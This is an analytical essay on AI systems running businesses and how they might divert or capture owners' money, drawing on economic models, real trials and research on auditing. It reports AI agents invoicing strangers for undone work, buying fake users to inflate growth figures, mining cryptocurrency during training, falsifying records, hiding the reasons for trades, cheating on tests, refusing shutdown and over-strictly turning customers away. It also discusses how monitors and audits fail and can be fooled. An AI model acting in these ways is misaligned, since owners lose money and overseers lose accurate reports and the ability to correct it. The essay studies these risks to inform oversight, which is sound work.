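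An AI manager's scruples could make it spend this way. The concern for other people that stops Thorstad from robbing a bank might lead an AI managing a freight firm to pay hauliers $40,000 a year more than they asked, because it thought their rates were too low to live on. The owner would gain if the higher rates kept good drivers and saved more than $40,000 in recruitment. But if the manager knew they wouldn't save that much and still recorded the extra money as a recruitment cost, it would be diverting her money to a good cause. Paying drivers for rest breaks that the law requires is different, because the owner had no right to that money.

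An AI system with good values might therefore still not be a safe steward. A system that cared only about the owner's profit would not overpay the hauliers, but it might cheat them on her behalf. A system that cared about other people would be less likely to commit a crime for her but more likely to be generous with her money. An owner who wants the second kind of manager could authorise such gifts by setting an annual budget for them.

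### Pinter's model of a divided agent

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a manager that diverts resources without consuming them. Each firm in the model has an AI agent and a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent uses *a* units for useful work and *b* units for an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering what the tests are meant to measure. The owner then hires workers, and the firm produces its goods.

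The agent values the firm's expected profit and also a proxy score from the unauthorised task, for which the owner would pay nothing. It chooses *b* to make the following sum as large as possible:

*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of income that people can expect to keep after a possible disaster. The proxy score is *f*(*b*) = *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀). A larger *ψ* (psi) means that the agent gives the score more weight, and *b*₀ controls how quickly extra diversion stops paying. If the agent diverts anything, it continues until

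*m* × Π′(*a*) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is the expected profit lost by moving one more unit of capacity away from useful work, and the right side is the proxy score gained. If diverting the first unit would cost more profit than it added to the score, the agent diverts nothing and behaves exactly as its owner would like, even though it has the wrong goal.

Prices limit diversion because AI and workers make each other more productive. When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms want fewer workers at the going wage. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until firms hire them all. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so diverting it costs more. In Pinter's main numerical example, halving useful capacity would raise the profit from one more unit by about 59% if wages stayed the same. But wages would fall by about 13%, which brings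 the increase to 74%.

Shared risk works against this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion anywhere raises the chance of a common disaster, such as a failure that spreads through shared computer systems. The disaster would destroy most of everyone's income but leave the agents' proxy scores intact. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore expects its own firm to keep less of its profit. Useful work then seems less worthwhile, so the agent diverts more.

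The two forces can produce three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. In each, agents divert as much as they expect others to. Pinter's figures imply the following outcomes.

| Share of capacity diverted | Output before any disaster (100 with no diversion) | Chance of disaster | Share of income people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99 | 14% | 86% |
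| 0.35 | 92 | 83% | 18% |
| 0.87 | 66 | 99% | 2% |

The agents have the same goals in every row and differ only in what they expect of one another. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents expected slightly more diversion than 0.35, they would divert more than they expected, and their expectations would climb towards 0.87. The low equilibrium is stable, but it would disappear if the weight on the proxy score, *ψ*, rose by about a fifth, from 0.023 to above 0.0272, leaving only the high equilibrium.

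Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they include an extreme disaster that destroys 99% of income. To get more realistic values, Pinter asked four language models for suggestions, three times each. Every set of central answers produced a single equilibrium, with agents diverting between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. We can learn little about real firms from this, because the language models were in effect asked how much agents would divert without any shared risk, and adding the risk barely raised the amounts they gave.

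AI managers might divert less in an economy that employed fewer people, even though falling wages would restrain them less. In a variant of Pinter's model, AI takes over more tasks, and labour's share of them falls from 65% to 55%. Useful AI work becomes more profitable, and diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity. Firms might respond by installing more AI, which could cancel the improvement.

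In another variant, a single supplier directs the agents at many firms. It takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, but also exposes them all to disaster, which discourages it. Either effect can be stronger.

Some of the model's assumptions are generous. The agent cares about profit, and if it didn't, it would divert everything. The owner also knows what the agent values, although she cannot control how it uses the capacity. Other assumptions may be harsher than reality. For example, the owner cannot switch to a supplier whose agents divert less. The feedback from shared risk would disappear if a disaster reduced the proxy score as much as it reduced profit.

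The model's most important limit for owners is that it includes diversion but not capture. All wages and dividends go to people, and the diverted capacity gives the agent a score that it cannot invest or use to keep its post. Pinter shows how managers without personal wants could make owners poorer, but not how those managers could become rich or powerful.

### How a lack of appetite cuts both ways

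An AI manager with no personal wants, and no person using it to take money, would spare the owner the problem of self-dealing. Ma and Shleifer explain that self-dealing is the hardest failing to discourage with pay. A manager who spends a dollar of the firm's money on prestige may get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it. If he owns 5% of the shares, the dollar costs him five cents, which may be enough to stop him. But a manager who pockets the dollar gains all of it, so a 5% stake will hardly deter him.

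But the stewards' personal wants also used up what they took. A servant who bought an estate had less left to use against the shareholders, and he eventually retired or died. If an AI manager spends the owner's money on needless punctuality or on hauliers, it is gone too. But any money the manager keeps as computing power or in an ever larger firm will still be there the next year. Since the manager need never retire, even small sums could build up.

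Pay gives the owner little control over such a manager. A bonus would not motivate a system that has no use for money, and a system that does have a use for it would spend the bonus on the same goal that led it to divert her money. The bonus could still be worth paying if it cost her less than the diversion, but she would be funding a goal she did not choose.

The threat of dismissal is no more dependable. In Bengal it worked because a servant's post was worth more to him than what he could steal. A system that cares only about this year's ratings loses nothing if the owner replaces it next year. A system with longer-term goals would have something to lose, but it would also have a reason to prevent its own dismissal, just as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Bostrom points out that software agents may care little whether a particular copy survives, provided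 that their goals do. Replacing one copy with another, or with a new version that has the same goal, would then be no punishment.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that courts could deter even an AI system with no personal wants by taking away its money and computing power, which they reason it needs for whatever it is trying to do. The penalty has to fall on the system that did wrong, which is difficult when systems can copy themselves, merge or vanish. The system must also have resources of its own to lose. In the freight company everything belongs to the owner, so she would bear any fine the firm received for its manager's conduct.

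## What AI systems have done when given a business to run

Since 2025 several companies have given AI agents real money and told them to run businesses. Most of the businesses have been tiny, and many have lost money. A manager can lose an owner's money through incompetence, or leave the owner to deal with people angered by the manager's recklessness. Neither is capture unless the manager also diverts money, so the reason for each loss matters more here than its size.

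### Claude's shop and its successors

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon's staff did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15, priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, and gave discounts to customers who pestered it.

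Claudius, the instance of Claude that ran the shop, lost money, mostly through incompetence. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. An owner might see this as generosity with her money. But Claudius also announced that it would end the discounts and was offering them again within days, which suggests poor memory more than a settled preference for its customers.

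The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared once Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it research prices before quoting them. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The boss ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

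By June 2026 Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, was saying of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) also reports his view that AI agents do better the simpler the business is. Andon's café in Stockholm and shop in San Francisco, where AI agents manage human staff, were running less smoothly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic about the café after its first two weeks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a later, unfavourable report by the news site SFGate, which visited the San Francisco shop in September and found that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

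Outsiders can also exploit a gullible manager. When Anthropic lent Claudius to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. *Fortune* journalists who tested a later Andon agent, Vendo, in 2026 were less successful. One of them forged a letter from a hotel to make a request look official, but Vendo refused the request. A gullible manager could lose an owner as much money as a dishonest one, but it would not keep the money for itself.

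### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026 Andon Labs published a harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which agents had to think of a business, build it and find customers. The test covered 15 real businesses, five for each of three leading models, and each business started with $1,000. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each agent had a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and could create other agents to help it. It had to deliver within 24 hours and give easy refunds, and it could not contact strangers to sell them things.

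All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first by doing very little, though it still lost money. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Andon thought Astra did so little more out of pessimism than because of the data, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

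Claude's business selling same-day funeral programmes had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338, and also the largest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $841. If Claude was chasing sales for their own sake, it was diverting its owner's money towards a proxy for profit. But new businesses often advertise at a loss to find their first customers, and three days is too short to tell whether the spending would have paid off. Claude turned 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, so inexperience probably caused some of the loss.

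The ranking is also fragile. Without the funeral business, Claude's average loss would have been about $128.

Nobody has reported that any of the three models kept money for itself or steered it to its maker. Gemini's only sale came through an advertisement on Google, which makes Gemini, but all 11 of Claude's sales also came through Google ads. Gemini did mislead outsiders by twice entering made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and by promising customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to give a false birth date.

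### Invoices to strangers

A trial in the summer of 2026 did more harm to outsiders. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours, and telling them to make as much money as they could. The agents sent 2,797 emails but found no customers, and the only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for faults and sent their owners free reports. When its email provider stopped it from sending more, it turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers. It billed strangers $12,350 for more detailed checks that they had not ordered and it had not done. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok emailed job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public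 forum, and later sent $81 of unrequested invoices. Bottleneck stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

Qwen was trying to make money for the owner, so this was not disloyalty, but its methods could have got her taken to court. If the strangers had paid even 5% of what Qwen billed, the business would have brought in about $620 and looked like the best of the seven. An absentee owner who read only the revenue figures might have given it more money.

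Andon's rules against approaching strangers may explain why MMM-Bench produced no comparable spam. But the two trials also used different models, so the rules may not be the reason.

The agents' bank accounts fell by only $360 in total, while Bottleneck spent about $2,800 on the computing that ran them. Faisal notes that Andon's figures exclude this cost, so the MMM-Bench businesses lost more than the table shows. A manager can also easily divert computing from the business, because the owner's bill can combine work on the business with work on anything else.

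Most of the agents spent much of their time asleep, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping may have been the cheapest option for an agent with no customers, though it would be shirking in a human manager.

### Money spent on looking successful

An earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, contains a clearer case of diversion. An OpenAI model ran a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. It improved the software but could not get past the security checks on the sites where it wanted to advertise. To raise the number of users as the deadline approached, it spent $99.50 of the owner's money hiring people through an app-testing service, and it set up the campaign to encourage these testers to pay for the app.

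Users rose from 61 to 66 over the day, and there was no new revenue. A freight manager could use the same trick on a larger scale by paying 100 firms $500 each to book $300 deliveries. The company would report $30,000 of extra revenue while losing $20,000, not counting the cost of the lorries.

In its plan, Saul described the purchase as a way to inflate the numbers, which is not what an owner would normally mean by growth. Saul's instruction was vague, though, and someone might defend the campaign as market research. Saul left the plan where Bottleneck could read it, so it was not hiding much. It pursued a proxy for growth at the owner's expense, but gained nothing it could use later.

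In another case, an AI agent diverted computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a research team linked to Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME by letting it practise on computer tasks. During training, the agent used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, though none of its tasks called for either. The team learned of this from security alerts. The case falls short of capture because it is unclear whether the agent would have had any use for the proceeds.

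### False reports to the owner

Diversion lasts longer if the owner's information is wrong, and several agents have misinformed the people they worked for. Claudius described discussing restocking with an Andon employee who did not exist. It later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, and used it to explain its odd behaviour to employees. Claudius had nothing obvious to gain from these inventions, which look like the result of confusion.

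Vendo's false records made its work look further along than it was. *Fortune* had asked it to buy supplies for a conference, and about 25 journalists sent it requests at once. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

An older experiment more closely resembles a steward lying to an owner. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a firm that badly needed better results. GPT-4 received an insider tip and used it to make a trade that would have benefited the firm, although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment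 shows that an AI manager can deceive an owner while trying to make money for her.

It's hard to tell a lie from a mistake in a single report, but easier over many. Suppose an auditor finds 20 false entries in the freight company's records, and 18 of them make the manager look better. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, a result at least that favorable to the manager would happen about once in 5,000 such audits. The manager might not be lying, since an overoptimistic one would make the same sort of mistake, but the owner would know which way to correct its reports.

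### Businesses that already had customers

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys existing businesses, which is closer to the freight company's situation. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on one, give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double the business's revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), people would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as filing taxes.

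By November Skyfall's system, Steve-001, was running three small online businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue had risen 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge. These are Skyfall's own figures, and they measure revenue, which can rise while the owner's income falls, as happened with Claude's funeral business. A person still approves the most important decisions.

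One incident at Skyfall matters more for capture than the sales do. Two of Steve's agents kept handing each other the same website update, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a third agent would settle such disputes. This was sensible, but a manager that can rewrite its own rules could also weaken the ones that protect the owner, who would want to approve such changes or at least hear about them.

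### Why these trials would have missed capture

Managers can capture their owners' returns only when there is something worth taking, as there was for the East India Company's servants in Bengal after the conquest. A business with $1,000 and no customers gives a manager almost nothing to divert. The trials' losses are therefore weak evidence either way about whether AI managers would be loyal in a profitable firm.

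Time was short too. A manager with 72 hours has little reason to hoard, because it has no post to protect and no chance to build up a reserve. A deadline may also encourage recklessness, as it seems to have done with Saul. Anthropic's shop ran long enough to avoid these problems, but Claudius could not pay for anything without a person's help.

In several trials the owners were also closely involved. Bottleneck recorded all of its seven agents' messages, actions and reasoning, and stepped in when strangers complained. The shops' customers were unusual too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company's first seven vending machines stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and staff at Anthropic treated tricking the shopkeeper as a game.

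An AI called Tally, which runs a business with $100 and publishes weekly reports, may have the nearest thing to an absentee owner. In *Week 2* (2026), Tally reports that its owner answered none of its requests that week, and that after 15 days it had earned and spent nothing. It is somewhat reassuring that Tally didn't spend the money while unsupervised, but Tally wrote the report itself.

The companies also have a stake in how their results are received. Andon has opened the platform behind its shops to other users, and Skyfall wants people to trust Steve. Both have published bad results along with good ones, which makes them more credible. But alarming stories attract attention, so a company could also gain by emphasizing its agents' worst moments.

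Simulations avoid some of these limits. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run an imaginary vending business for a year, and as of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench, so success in a simulation may not carry over to a real market. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in a real firm.

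### A trial that could detect capture

A better trial would start with profitable firms and run for a long simulated period. The researchers would build the market themselves so that they knew how much an honest and competent manager could have paid the owner. The difference between that amount and what the AI paid would be the owner's total loss, and the researchers would then need to find out how much of it came from diversion.

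Researchers could test whether an AI manager's losses come from incompetence alone by varying what it believes about supervision. Suppose a freight company loses $80,000 a year when its manager believes an auditor reads everything, and $200,000 when it believes nobody does. If the auditor corrects no mistakes, an incompetent manager should lose about the same amount either way, so the extra $120,000 would point to diversion or carelessness. To tell those two apart, the researchers would trace the payments to see who benefited, and compare the manager's private forecasts with what it told the owner.

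They would need many firms. Suppose luck typically moves a freight company's yearly profit by $200,000 in either direction (one standard deviation), and the researchers want to detect $50,000 of extra diversion when nobody is watching. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of firms needed in each group at

16 × (200,000 / 50,000)² = 256,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MMM-Bench had five businesses per model.

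To distinguish capture from ordinary diversion, the trial would have to run for several simulated years and track the resources the manager could use without the owner's permission, such as prepaid computing power or accounts that only it could open. If those resources grew each year, the researchers would check whether the manager was also becoming harder to replace. They could have the owner dismiss it at different times and measure how much profit the firm lost while a new manager took over.

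In a crude test of capture during the *Fortune* trial, a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a person, and it refused. But a shop manager should refuse a customer's order to resign. A proper test of capture would need the owner to order the manager to hand over the passwords, the contracts and the money.

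## Whether AI monitors could give owners what distance denied them

An owner who suspects her AI manager of diverting money can have a second AI check its work. The East India Company's directors waited over a year for an answer from Calcutta, but an AI auditor could read all of the freight company's payments within minutes.

An AI auditor would also be cheap. Suppose the company makes 12,000 payments a year, and a person needs half an hour to check each one against the contract and the delivery record. At $50 an hour, checking them all would cost $300,000, more than the $200,000 the manager diverts. An AI auditor that charged 50 cents a payment would cost $6,000.

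Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a far larger review, a search for cases in which Claude models had entered outsiders' computer systems without permission during security tests. The company screened about 481 million records of its models' work, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records.

### Records, judgement and power

To stop a steward from diverting money, an owner needs records of the steward's actions, someone able to judge them, and the power to act on the findings. AI helps most with the records. An AI manager's actions leave a log. Many systems also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives auditors a kind of evidence landlords never had about their bailiffs, and an auditor could sometimes find a plan to pad a bill before the manager carried it out.

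This advantage may be shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One reason is that newer models can do harder work without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

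Records also have to be complete. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents but missed a set of records that held a fourth. Anthropic discovered that set only while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The freight company's manager keeps its records, so an auditor that read every invoice might still miss a side agreement the manager had left out.

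AI adds little to the owner's power. A monitor could hold back a suspicious payment, but only if the bank followed the owner's orders rather than the manager's. Proof of diversion is also of limited use when replacing the manager would cost the owner more than the diversion does. Switching managers would cost the freight company's owner $3 million, equivalent to $300,000 a year, so she would do better to tolerate any smaller annual diversion. A perfect audit showing that she was losing $200,000 a year would leave her no better off unless it helped her block the payments or recover the money.

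### Judging the auditor

An owner who cannot judge the manager's work cannot tell whether a clean report from an auditor means that the manager is honest or that the auditor missed something. If she hired another AI system to check the auditor, she would have to judge that system too.

An owner cannot rely on asking AI systems how they have behaved. When the UK's AISI tested five leading models on computer-security tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

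But she can test an auditor without knowing anything about freight. If she has someone slip 50 false invoices into the accounts and the auditor reports 45 of them, she knows it catches about 90% of frauds of that kind. She learns much less about frauds that nobody thought to plant.

Shareholders in large companies usually leave such judgements to a board of directors. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a board whose human chief executive can consult an AI system in private. In the model, a chief executive who asks the board for help reveals that she could not solve a problem herself, and so risks dismissal. To encourage her to ask anyway, shareholders choose directors who will sometimes retain her even when a better replacement is available.

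A chief executive with an AI adviser needs the board less, so shareholders have to choose even friendlier directors, and dismissals become rarer. Giving directors their own AI weakens this effect, but reverses it only if AI improves their skills more than the chief executive's. The firm can still gain overall if AI makes the chief executive better at her job.

Ferreira and Li's adviser has no aims of its own. An AI manager might be even harder to oversee, because it might never need to ask for help, and its owner would then lose one of the main ways to discover a steward's weaknesses.

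### Auditors with the manager's blind spots

An auditor can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the manager. This is most likely when both run on the same model, as the AI manager of Anthropic's office shop and its AI boss did, but different models also share many errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even with models from other companies.

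Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own maker, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. An auditor less able than the freight company's manager might therefore object to good decisions, and the owner would not know whether to believe the auditor or the manager.

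Hiring several auditors helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that *n* AI judges carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. Here *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For ten small open-weight judges it was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4.

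A different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper specialised judges and found that the two kinds also made correlated errors.

Hossain and colleagues did find one useful exception. The errors of leading models and of small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, although the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. Suppose the freight company's auditor misses 10% of padded bills, and the owner adds another. If the two miss shares *u* and *v* of the padded bills, the share that gets past both is

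*u* × *v* + *ρ* × √(*u*(1 − *u*) × *v*(1 − *v*)).

| Second auditor | Share it misses on its own | Correlation with first auditor | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Equally good, similar leading model | 10% | 0.56 | 6% |
| Weaker open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% |

On these figures, the owner would do better to add the weak auditor than a second excellent one. But the weak auditor would also flag many honest bills, which someone would have to check. The correlations also come from a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies. On one set of replies, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. A weak auditor may therefore be more useful for flagging suspicious bills than for voting on whether they are dishonest.

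### Rival firms with the same manager

Comparing the results of rival firms may not expose a bad steward if one AI model runs most of them.

In an industry of 100 similar freight companies, a model might divert $200,000 a year from each one it manages. If it manages only one, that company's profit will fall almost $200,000 short of the industry average. If it manages 90, each will fall only $20,000 short, because the average will have fallen too. Luck typically moves a company's yearly profit by $200,000, so no owner would notice a $20,000 shortfall.

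Owners could still discover the diversion by pooling their accounts and recording which manager each company used. The ten companies with other managers would earn $200,000 more on average, about three times the gap that luck would typically produce between groups of those sizes. But the comparison fails if the same model runs all 100 companies or if rival models divert about as much. Kim and colleagues' results make similar diversion by rival models more plausible, though they concern wrong answers in a quiz, which are very different from padded bills.

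### Catching a cheat without stopping it

Even an auditor that caught every false entry might not stop the practice. The freight company's manager would probably give work to many AI agents, which could see from shared records how others had met their targets.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads in such teams. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so only a program rigged for that test could pass them all. The agents' instructions forbade rigging and told them to report any task they could not complete.

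Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Among agents that could see the team's record, 94% cheated when it showed a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

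In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats cheated as well. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat gives later agents permission, but that the record also shows them how to cheat, even when the cheat was rejected. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

Early warnings worked much better than late ones. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 of 80 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 of 80 after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying only from 96% to 68%. The freight company's auditor should therefore check bills before the company pays them, since an annual audit would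 give a trick months to spread.

Replacing an agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. A fresh copy may therefore behave better even if the threat of replacement does not deter the model.

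The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a real firm.

### Managers that suspect a test

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A manager that behaves better when it suspects a test undermines audits most, because the owner may hire it based on conduct that won't last.

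Such suspicion is now common. In one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has published little about how suspicion changes what Mythos 5.2 does. A suspicious model might behave better, worse or much the same.

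Once the manager is at work, the suspicion that an auditor may be reading any payment could protect the owner by giving the manager a reason to make every payment honestly. The Company's servants similarly behaved better when they feared dismissal. This works only if the manager cannot tell a check from ordinary business.

### How much checking is worth buying

Pinter extends the model of a divided agent by letting owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. With verification of intensity *s*, the weight the agent gives that score falls from *ψ*₀ to

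*ψ* = *ψ*₀ × e^(−*s*).

The cost rises with the square of *s*, so cutting the weight to a quarter costs four times as much as halving it.

If one owner buys more verification, her agent does more useful work and she profits. But if every owner does so, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less than each owner expected, which gives the agents more reason to divert and partly offsets the effect of the verification. If there is no risk of a shared disaster, people as a whole would gain if all owners bought slightly less verification than they would choose. If there is such a risk, extra verification also makes the disaster less likely, which may or may not outweigh the effect of higher wages.

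Pinter finds a clearer gain when owners move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. For example, a firm with 100 units of capacity has 90 useful units if its agent diverts 10. If the firm instead buys 95 units and spends the savings on verification that cuts diversion to 5, it still has 90 useful units. If all firms do this, the chance of a disaster falls, and the agents have more reason to do useful work.

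The result applies to small changes, and Pinter assumes that verification works and that owners know how well it works. An owner who cannot judge her auditor might give up useful capacity and get a worthless certificate in return.

### Making audits harder to fool

The owner should choose and pay the auditor herself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could redact their review for METR or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they relied only on Anthropic's own report. They expected the terms of future reviews to differ. The freight company's auditor should get its evidence directly from the bank and the hauliers, and should preferably come from a company that does not also supply the manager.

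Some checks should be unpredictable. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases after learning that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests as well.

The owner could do something similar by picking 30 of the year's 12,000 payments at random and asking another haulier or supplier what it would have charged for the same job. If the manager had overpaid by $200 on 1,000 payments, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. At $500 a check, the sample would cost $15,000. The owner should also check every large payment, because a manager could hide the whole $200,000 in a single bill that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

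The freight company's owner also needs results she can measure without relying on the manager or the auditor, as the East India Company's directors could with their cargoes until the conquest of Bengal. She can see how much cash reaches her bank account and ask customers whether their goods arrived. But her dividend could mislead her. If fuel prices halved and the manager kept the savings, she would receive as much as before.

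## How fast small diversions add up

Even good auditors would miss some diversion, and the money they miss can grow. Suppose the freight company's owner spends her whole $1 million dividend every year, while the manager puts the $200,000 it diverts each year into a hidden fund. If capital earns 10% a year, a company that could distribute $1.2 million a year is worth $12 million. After a little over 20 years, the fund would be worth $12 million too. The owner might not have noticed, because she would still have received her $1 million every year.

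### The leakage argument

Millidge argues that owners can't keep control of a fast-growing economy unless they capture all the new value. If they let 1% of it go to newcomers, the newcomers will hold some of the capital in the next round. The owners then lose another 1% each round, so their share shrinks geometrically, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a similar end point. In one of its scenarios, AI systems control their own earnings and build up capital alongside people. The AI systems respect human property, but the human share of the economy gradually vanishes.

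Neither argument shows that this would happen soon. Owners who lost 1% of their share in each round would still have half their original share after 69 rounds. Millidge expects the original owners to be almost entirely diluted within a few generations, but that depends on a guess that incumbents today keep less than half of the value. Losing half in each round would leave owners with an eighth after three. But much of what incumbents lose today goes to the founders of new firms, who have not diverted anything. A manager would have to divert far more than 1% in each round to dilute an owner that quickly.

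### A simple model of diversion

The model below is an illustration devised for this comparison. It is neither Millidge's nor a forecast. Owners' wealth earns a return of *r* a year. Managers divert a fraction *d* of that return and reinvest it, also at *r*. The owners spend a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at a yearly rate of

*r* × (1 − *d*) − *c*.

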